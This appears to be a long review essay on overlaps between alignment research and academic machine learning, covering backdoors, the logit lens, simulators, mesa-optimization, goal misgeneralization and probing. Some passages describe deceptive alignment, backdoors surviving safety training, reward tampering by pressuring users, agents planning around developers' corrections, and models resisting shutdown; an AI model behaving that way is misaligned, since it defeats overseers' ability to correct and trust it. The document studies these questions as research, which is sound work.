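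In a forum discussion of his argument, Casper said that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him, and that disentanglement researchers had produced valuable methods for building interpretable networks while the alignment community had not. A commenter replied that it is normal for two groups to work on the same topic in different terms, but that it becomes a problem when isolation causes confusion or wastes resources. The commenter wanted specific cases, such as someone claiming a result as new when it was already in another paper.

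The commenter's demand was reasonable, and the evidence on superposition does not clearly meet it. Arora and colleagues had the idea of overlapping meanings and of using a sparse dictionary to separate them, but they did not show when a trained network would use superposition rather than drop features. The weaker charge, that the 2017 and 2020 articles gave readers too little help in finding related work, is well supported.

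Some older ideas also remained unused. Suppose a network has features for red, blue, triangle and square. A red triangle beside a blue square activates all four, and so does a blue triangle beside a red square, so a plain sum of features is the same for both scenes. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and Elhage and colleagues explicitly left it aside. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that interpretability researchers should look for clues in the many existing proposals for representing such combinations. It warns that some directions in a network may act as identifiers that link other features. Researchers searching for directions with a meaning of their own could miss or misread these.

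### Deceptive alignment and backdoors

Casper similarly compared deceptive alignment to backdoors. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal, and acts on that goal when it expects to get away with it. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular cue. Security researchers study how to find and remove backdoors.

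According to Casper, detecting and fixing deceptive alignment is almost the same technical problem as doing so for backdoors. In both cases, a model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves under conditions that the testers did not try. The two differ mainly in origin, since an attacker usually plants a backdoor, while deception would develop as a side effect of training. Casper thought this difference often mattered little to an engineer. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues understood the connection and already worked on backdoors.

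One reader called the comparison between deceptive alignment and backdoors a big stretch. Whether a model is deceptive depends more on how it reasons, and on the standards we use to judge that reasoning, than on any sharp change in its behavior. Methods for detecting backdoors would be enough if deception just meant behaving very differently when a certain cue appears, but a deceptive model might never behave in a way that looks very different from an honest one.

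The objection limits what a backdoor detector can guarantee, but backdoors are still useful for research. A researcher who plants one knows which models have it and what the hidden behaviour is, and can therefore measure how well a detector or repair method works. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic used backdoored language models as stand-ins for deceptive ones and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the planted behaviour. This is useful evidence about the training methods but weaker evidence about deception, because behaviour that develops without being planted may be stored differently in the network and may be easier or harder to remove.

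## Alignment ideas that reappeared in mainstream machine learning

Casper wanted alignment researchers to read more academic work. The opposite complaint is that academics publish ideas, or overlook objections, that alignment researchers had already written down. We can check such a complaint by comparing the dates, claims and reference lists of the two works. The academic paper may cite the alignment work, make the same claim without citing it, or share only a word with it. Academics who don't cite the earlier work may still have had the idea independently.

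### The logit lens

The clearest case of credited borrowing began with *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post described a simple way to see what a language model is about to predict before it has finished computing.

The largest version of GPT-2 represents each position in a text as a list of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers revise one after another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix W, which has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Nostalgebraist applied this final step to the earlier layers as well:

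p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. These scores are called logits, which is where the name "logit lens" comes from. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later layers gave sensible predictions that gradually approached the final one. For instance, the prediction for what follows "an aut" was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

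Nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere, and warned that the logit lens shows only some of the information in the activations. The post originally presented the model as discarding its input almost at once. Two commenters suggested also measuring the change from the input's side, which made the jump after the first layer look much smaller, and nostalgebraist added the new plots.

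*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the logit lens post and tests its method on other models. The logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two of them, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature differently. For example, a model might have two tokens, "red" with output weights (1, 0) and "blue" with output weights (0, 1). A hidden state of (3, 0) then gives scores of 3 and 0, or a 95% probability of "red". If a middle layer stores that state rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 3), and a later layer rotates it back, the logit lens shows 95% "blue" at the middle layer even though the model's final output is 95% "red". The tuned lens deals with this by training a separate translation for each layer.

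Nostalgebraist had anticipated some of this, noting in the post that the lens would not work on a model that rotated its activations at each layer, and reporting in a May 2021 update that a different decoder helped greatly with some models. The 2023 paper turned these remarks into a method and a controlled test. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who also credit the post, group the lens with older probing methods and note that both have been criticized for giving largely incomplete causal explanations.

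### Two environments proposed on the Alignment Forum

Langosco and colleagues took the ideas for two of their test environments from Alignment Forum posts. In 2019, Barnett had suggested a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent gets a reward only for opening chests. An agent trained where keys are scarce might come to value the keys themselves. The other maze, based on a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, has the agent look for a piece of cheese that always lies in the same corner during training.

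The 2022 paper credits both proposals when describing its environments and cites both posts. Langosco and colleagues built working versions from Procgen, an academic collection of video games, and observed the kind of failure that the proposals were meant to show. They also thanked Hubinger for guidance. Credit was easy to give in this case because the team had formed through the AI Safety Camp, a training programme for alignment research, and already knew the people whose posts they cited.

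### Language models as simulators of characters

For years, alignment researchers discussed AIs as agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus posted *Simulators* on LessWrong. According to *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the post argued that language models like GPT, which are trained to predict text, are simulators rather than any of these, and that the characters in their text are "simulacra". A character can have goals that the model lacks, much as an animal has goals but the laws of physics that govern its movements do not.

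Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claimed that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text in order to predict the next word, and that these inferences affect what it writes.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, even contradictions. He trained a small language model on the text without labeling the articles by author. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the type of author from the model's activations with 98% accuracy. When he started the model from the average activations for the first type of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time, even though the model had no consistent beliefs of its own.

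Andreas's reference list contains no forum posts, so the overlap with janus is uncredited. Andreas may well have reached the idea independently. He thanks reviewers for EMNLP, an NLP conference, for comments on early versions, so he had a draft some time before December and perhaps before janus's post. The idea also predates both texts. In 2020 the philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, a remark janus quotes.

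*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by the academic researcher Shanahan with McDonell and Reynolds, borrows the idea with credit. It names janus when it introduces simulacra and lists two LessWrong posts as references, but it does not cite Andreas's NLP paper.

| | janus, September 2022 | Andreas, December 2022 | Shanahan and colleagues, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model as a whole have goals? | No | No | No |
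| What determines the character? | The prompt | The model's guess about the author of the text | The conversation, which gradually narrows a range of characters |
| Does the model represent the character internally? | Not tested | Partly, according to experiments | No position taken |
| Main purpose | To reason about the alignment of very capable predictors | To explain and improve language models' coherence | To describe chatbots without treating them as people |

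The three works agree on the first row and mostly on the second. Only Andreas offers evidence on the third. The academic papers therefore repeated a view of language models but added to it in different ways.

Shanahan and colleagues added ways to check the idea from outside the model. Suppose a chatbot plays 20 questions and claims to be thinking of an object. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one every time we asked. If we regenerate the chatbot's final answer, it sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it had never settled on one. They suggest a similar test for false statements. A chatbot that is making things up will give widely varying answers when we regenerate them, while one that has learned a falsehood will keep repeating it. One that plays a deceptive character may also be consistent within a conversation, but is likely to contradict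 itself across conversations, because it must tell different lies to people who know different things.

*Nature* published a version of Shanahan's paper in 2023, and researchers still cite it, for instance in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). Some of the credit for the simulator framing has moved to this academic version. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) cites Andreas, janus and Shanahan's paper together for the idea that a chatbot plays an entity with beliefs. However, *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) attributes the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan's paper alone, so its readers have to follow that reference to find janus.

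A paper's use of the word "simulacra" is not enough to establish a link to janus. For example, *Character-LLM* (2023) uses the word but traces its subject to computer game characters and older research on lifelike artificial characters, including work from 1981 and 1994.

### Learned optimizers

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a model that was itself an optimizer, one that searched for whatever scored best on its own objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer and worried that its objective might differ from the one used to train it.

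von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, adopted the term and credited it to Hubinger's paper. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Their hypothesis was that the network fits a small model of its own to each sequence as it reads. For a sequence s₁, s₂, …, s_t, the inner model predicts each item as Φ times the one before, and the network adjusts Φ to reduce

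L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

where the sum covers the steps seen so far. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, in which each number doubles. If Φ starts at 0, a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 1, so the prediction for the next number is 1 × 4 = 4. Two more steps raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the predictions to 6 and 7. The right answer is 8, with Φ = 2.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can perform one such step. When they trained a single-layer network of this kind, it learned almost exactly that procedure. Deeper networks behaved like several steps of a more refined version. The theory also led them to design a new type of layer that finds the best Φ at once, and a two-layer network that used it outperformed every other model they tested.

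The term "mesa-optimization" came from alignment research, but most of the method in "Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers" came from academic work on networks that learn how to learn, including the same team's earlier proof that transformers can solve regression problems by gradient descent. The experiments support the first half of Hubinger's scenario, that ordinary training can produce an optimizer inside a network. They are much weaker evidence for the second half, that this optimizer may pursue a different goal from the one the network was trained on, because in the training task lowering the inner error helps the network lower the outer one.

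Von Oswald and colleagues came closest to finding a conflict between a learned procedure and a task when they gave trained networks a new task, a list of questions each followed by its answer. In training, every item had predicted the next, so the networks also treated each answer as if it predicted the following, unrelated question. This added n − 1 false pairs to a list of n examples, and the networks' predictions briefly got worse before they got better. The networks were applying a learned procedure where it no longer fit, which is part of what concerned Hubinger, but nothing in their behavior resembled a plan to pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish learned optimization from pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without containing an optimizer.

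### Two meanings of "debate"

"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not answer a hard question alone could still recognise a lie once the opposing system had pointed it out. People could then supervise systems with more knowledge than they have.

In 2023, Du and colleagues used the name "multiagent debate" for a procedure in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This made their answers to arithmetic and factual questions more accurate. Du and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal and distinguish their method from it. The two methods share little more than the name, because the later one has no judge and no reward for exposing an opponent's mistake. If all the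 copies make the same mistake, they can agree on it. That would lower a maths test score by only a few points, but it would make the method unsuitable for catching a dishonest system.

### Rewards in the "Era of Experience"

A more heated dispute concerns "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 preprint by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data, and propose to base its rewards on things it can measure in the world. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user says they are.

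The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that by 2011 people had understood the flaws in proposals to reward an agent for measurements such as a user's step count. The agent could earn this reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Alignment researchers call interference with the process that produces the reward "reward tampering". The agent could also tamper with user feedback by pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes did not think that using feedback to choose among many possible rewards would help if a capable agent would behave dangerously under all of them.

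Silver had considered part of this objection. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said that a system that noticed people's distress could change course long before it covered the world in paperclips, though he did not claim to have the answers. The disagreement is largely about whether such corrections would keep working. Byrnes accepts that developers can usually notice bad behaviour, change the reward and retrain, and he expects this to work for some time, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. One reader suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. Byrnes answered that they could probably train existing models out of flagrant cheating without new ideas, but that he, Silver and Sutton were discussing systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

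The theorem by Skalse and colleagues partly supports Byrnes, since almost any fixed combination of signals can be hacked in principle, but it does not cover a reward that changes in response to feedback. For agents that can plan around their developers, Byrnes's objection still seems stronger than Silver's answer, because the answer depends on the feedback staying honest.

Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton left known objections unanswered. This is not a rediscovery, because they did not repeat a result from alignment research. The use of forum posts in alignment research is a poor excuse for not answering the objections, since the 2011 work Byrnes cites, Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", was a conference paper.

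### What changes between a forum post and a paper

In most of these cases, the academic version added something the alignment version lacked. Andreas measured what janus had only described, Langosco's team built environments that had only been proposed, and von Oswald's team expressed a loosely defined idea as an equation they could test. Each also narrowed the question. For example, the encyclopedia experiment concerns authors with two fixed sets of beliefs, and Andreas warns that real language models show only small parts of what he describes.

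The academic papers asked narrower questions but kept more of the concern about harm than one might expect. Andreas discusses harm, mainly from false answers and from people who deliberately prompt a model to imitate someone malicious, though he does not consider the far more capable predictors that concerned janus. Shanahan and colleagues end with a danger close to those that alignment researchers discuss. Stories about AIs that fight for survival are common in the training data, so a chatbot may act out such a character. If it can send email or use a bank account, its actions would have real consequences even if it has no real desire to survive.

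Shanahan and colleagues do not discuss an objection that LessWrong readers had raised to the name "simulator", which is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might give a large number followed by its two prime factors. Its author could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number to predict what follows. A good predictor may therefore need abilities that none of the people it imitates have. One defender replied that the word describes only the process of generating text step by step, not how the model works inside. Shanahan and colleagues write that a simulator is at least as capable as all its characters together, which is compatible with the objection. They also warn that the distinction between simulator and character may break down in models further trained with human feedback,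 which include nearly all commercial chatbots.

Research on shutdown has fewer examples of ideas whose origin was forgotten. Langosco and colleagues cite papers from 2015 and 2017 for the concern that an AI system might prevent its operators from switching it off. Alignment organisations such as Palisade Research and Apollo Research ran some of the best-known experiments of 2025 on models that resist shutdown or recognise when someone is testing them, continuing the alignment community's own work.

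Academics can reasonably be excused for missing a forum post, because posts can be very long, their writers may use pseudonyms, and important corrections may appear in later edits or comments. Forum writers also miss earlier work. Janus discovered only late that someone on LessWrong had already asked whether alignment research was relevant to GPT and had made much the same observation as janus. A commenter also pointed out that janus's short history of the subject left out neural language models from the early 2000s and 2011.

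The defence works best for someone in Andreas's position, who would have had to find a three-month-old post on a website outside his field. It works less well as a general excuse, because the papers on role-play, the tuned lens and goal misgeneralization all cite forum posts, and two of them cite posts by writers known only by a pseudonym.

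## Experiments on systems that learn the wrong goal or the wrong rule

When Langosco and colleagues turned forum proposals into working environments, they got results much like those that robustness researchers had published two years earlier. In both cases, a system passed its ordinary tests, but a change in its inputs revealed that it had learned an unintended rule. Alignment researchers mostly changed the environment and watched which goal an agent pursued, while robustness researchers often changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and measured how much the resulting models differed on unusual inputs.

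### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin game CoinRun began as an academic benchmark. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen. The obstacles changed from level to level, but the agent always started at the far left and the coin was at the far right. An agent that just headed right and dodged obstacles would therefore have looked successful on every new level.

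Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often.

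They also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest at the end wall. When they made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so inspecting the critic to find the agent's goal would have given the wrong answer.

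In the cheese maze, the agent kept going to the top right corner after the cheese had moved. It stopped relying on location only when the cheese's position varied over quite a large region during training. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

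In Keys and Chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. No proxy goal matched this reward perfectly, but the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly always sensible. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in their inventory display.

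Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by testing an agent on longer episodes than it was trained on. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it carries a shield, which destroys the monster. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, the shields had often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

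Shah and colleagues' language model example needed no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6, in which the model asks for the value of each unknown and then answers. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question. A robustness researcher could equally say that the examples contained a spurious pattern, because each included a question. Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to produce the failure, and they acknowledge that such cases are little evidence of how often it would happen in practice.

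### Same training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard test scores were almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

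D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, which produced 100 models. The models' scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same procedure could therefore produce models that relied on gender to very different degrees.

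By contrast, Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across random seeds. The training data fit more than one goal, yet something in the training kept leading agents to the same one. The researchers expected agents to favour proxies built from simpler features.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this sort of preference in classifiers. They separated a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. Each example had a core feature z_c, which gave the right answer 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature z_s, which was no more reliable and usually less. The network received a mixture of the two:

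x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the α's set the strength of each feature. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut, and counted as bias only the network's additional reliance on it. When both features were equally reliable, networks preferred the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong, they relied on it more than the best classifier did, even if it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear ones were relatively unbiased.

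The effect also appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the answer, a standard image network relied more on the colour of the shape that covered more pixels, even if that colour was a less reliable guide. This might help explain CoinRun, where the end of the level is a tall wall and the coin is small, but Hermann and colleagues did not test agents. The explanation also fits the critic better than the actor, which ran through the wall.

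### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two kinds of experiment. They used the maze with the yellow line, varied the random seed as D'Amour and colleagues had, and cited both literatures.

They first found that the original comparison between line and gem was uneven, because shrinking the picture to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent receives made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze with pure colours and no dead ends. This cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

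In their main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several equally competent ones had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Retraining an agent with only the seed changed could therefore turn an apparent preference for colour into one for shape.

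The reason lies largely in how computers store colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can find a yellow line through either of those channels, and the training gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Against a black background, the choice determines what it can see later:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
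|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem | Sees only the red line |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both | Sees only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel takes the gem over the red line because it cannot see the red line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by offering agents a red line and a green line. Roughly half the agents preferred each line, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. The rest of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which does not fit the table.

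They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. Only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when each line appeared in a single channel. A developer who trains only one large model cannot tell whether it is a similar outlier.

Underspecification predicts this result, which is the best direct evidence that at least one standard example of goal misgeneralization is a case of underspecification. The result also shows how easily an observer can misidentify a goal after seeing one pair of objects. But the maze was tiny, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect it was too simple for agents to learn about shape at all. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

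### Language models and agents since 2025

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a seed experiment on 270 small transformers. The networks learned to accept or reject strings of brackets from examples on which two rules agreed. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts ")(".

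Every network got at least 99% of ordinary test strings right. On strings like ")(", most networks consistently followed one rule or the other. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the seed and settings. A few one-layer networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half the strings they had learned to reject. Li and colleagues suggest that this rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar input. They also trained 79 language models to turn statements into questions, and the models split between the correct grammatical rule and the simpler one of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front.

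So a bracket classifier can follow an unintended rule as coherently as the coin agent ran to the wall.

Larger models sometimes depend less on the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of the language model Qwen2.5 with 80 different seeds and continued its training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, one that could not answer in the required format and one that did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion version learned the format with every seed. But the data in this experiment taught the skill, and the larger model just needed fewer examples to learn it. Size may help much less when two rules fit the data equally well. The larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested was far more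 accurate than ResNet-50 on low-contrast pictures, 46% against 9%, yet accuracy varied more between its copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, models trained by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 40.1% when the spurious correlation was 10% and 37.1% when it was 90%. The largest model lost 4.2 points and the smallest lost 1.6, so larger models were not clearly more robust, though the differences are small.

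*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents on a simulated stock portfolio. The agents went through a change of goal, for example between maximising profits and minimising emissions, and had to state their goal at the end. When this change was the only pressure on them, agents that had drifted from their assigned goal almost always described a mixture of the two goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal outright. This looks like the equal weights in the two-feature example, but the goals came from instructions rather than training, and what an agent states may differ from what it does.

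Theoretical work has meanwhile become more similar to the older literature. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This is nearly the same idea as underspecification, applied to goals instead of prediction rules. Like the older idea, it shows only that the failure is possible.

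### Which remedies work in both settings

In experiments, more varied training data has helped both classifiers and agents. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each CoinRun level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level.

The 2% result from CoinRun does not hold everywhere. In the three gridworlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training worked only when the true goal and the proxy came apart in about 1% of levels in one gridworld and about 10% in the other two. Choosing levels by the agent's regret usually lowered that threshold. The most advanced version, which was given the best possible score for each level, succeeded in every gridworld even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it had to estimate that score in a version of Keys and Chests, it did worse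 than ordinary training. Someone also has to include levels that separate the goals, or let the system create them, which is hard if nobody has thought of the proxy.

Ensembles are a less certain remedy. Shah and colleagues proposed training several models and deferring to a person when they disagree, but did not test this. Results from classifiers are encouraging because disagreement does signal unfamiliar input. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test pictures and 51% of pictures showing objects in unusual settings. But if CoinRun agents run to the right regardless of seed, an ensemble of them would agree on the wrong goal and never defer to a person.

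One answer is to force the models to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) did this for classifiers. It trained several predictors that fit the labelled data but disagreed on unlabelled examples from the new setting, then used a few labels to choose among them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) cited that method and applied a related one to an agent. The system explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the one about the coin.

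After further training in the new levels, the agent reached the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for one that moved right at random. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without a human choosing between them, reached it 65.4% of the time. The remedy seems to carry over, but it is hardly the complete solution claimed in the paper's subtitle. The algorithm is proprietary, the test covered only one game, and some of the gain may come from practice in levels that the standard agent never saw.

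Invariance methods look for rules that hold across several training environments and discard those that hold in only some. Langosco and colleagues suggested them for goal misgeneralization but did not test them. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) had already tried one on CoinRun, with a network that copied a skilled player's moves, and reported better results on new levels. But the coin was not moved, so the test could not show whether the network had learned to go to the coin or to the end of the level. Such a method would also be unlikely to help in the original game, because both rules hold in every training level and the method would discard neither. Any remedy also needs a fair comparison with ordinary training. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites earlier evidence that ordinary training can be surprisingly robust when carefully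 tuned, and therefore counts a benchmark as valid only if ordinary training fails on it.

Shah and colleagues also hoped that interpretability would let developers choose models that give good answers for good reasons. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. How a bracket network distributed its attention on ordinary strings usually predicted whether it would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But switching off the components that tracked nesting showed that some had been working against the rule. A developer could use attention patterns to choose between finished models, but could not assume that strengthening those components would make a model more likely to apply the rule.

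## Newer interpretability methods tested against older baselines

Using attention patterns to choose between models makes sense only if no simpler check works as well. Comparing new methods with older baselines can also measure how much is lost by overlooking earlier work. If a plain linear classifier matches a new interpretability tool at the tool's own task, the people who built the tool without trying the classifier could have saved some effort. Failing to cite earlier work matters much less if the new tool clearly performs better.

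Researchers have compared contrast-consistent search, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors with older baselines. All three methods came from the alignment community or became popular there.

### What researchers already knew about probes

By 2021, NLP researchers had good reasons to distrust a high probe score. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random labels, had shown that part of a score can come from the probe instead of the network. Another check replaced the trained network with one whose weights were still random. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could predict grammatical properties very well from untrained networks if they had plenty of labelled examples. An untrained network's output still contains information about the input words, though in scrambled form, and a probe with enough examples can learn which words are usually nouns.

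In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the properties that probes find. They deleted properties such as part of speech from the model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. They found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing it worsened the predictions.

A newer method should beat both a simple alternative and a randomised version of itself, and interventions should confirm that the network uses what the method finds.

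### Contrast-consistent search

People cannot label the answers to questions that they cannot answer themselves, so alignment researchers would like to read what a language model knows directly from its activations. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this without labels, which they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. They then subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

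[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistent outputs, and the second penalises uncertain ones. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true".

Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name for CCS, and "self-supervised" a more accurate description than "unsupervised", because the method needs paired true and false statements. He also noted that researchers had trained probes without labels before. Principal component analysis, which dates from 1901, finds the direction along which data vary most. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that, according to the original paper's figures, applying it to the differences between paired activations gave 97% of CCS's accuracy. Most of CCS's success therefore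 came from the contrast pairs, and its new loss function added little.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) later proved that a probe can minimize the loss by detecting something other than knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0. A probe with outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is consistent (its outputs sum to 1) and fully confident (each output is 0 or 1), so its loss is exactly zero.

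The experiments show that real probes often learn such properties, which the proof alone does not establish. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, probes tended to detect which word was there instead of whether a film review was positive. When the prompts mentioned a character's opinion of the film, probes could detect that opinion instead. Methods based on principal components and clustering had the same weakness. The irrelevant word works much like Hewitt and Liang's random labels, since both show whether a probe can succeed at something unrelated to what it is supposed to measure.

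Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS in 2023, along with a probe trained on labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that other properties are as consistent as truth. For example, if a statement is widely believed, its negation usually isn't.

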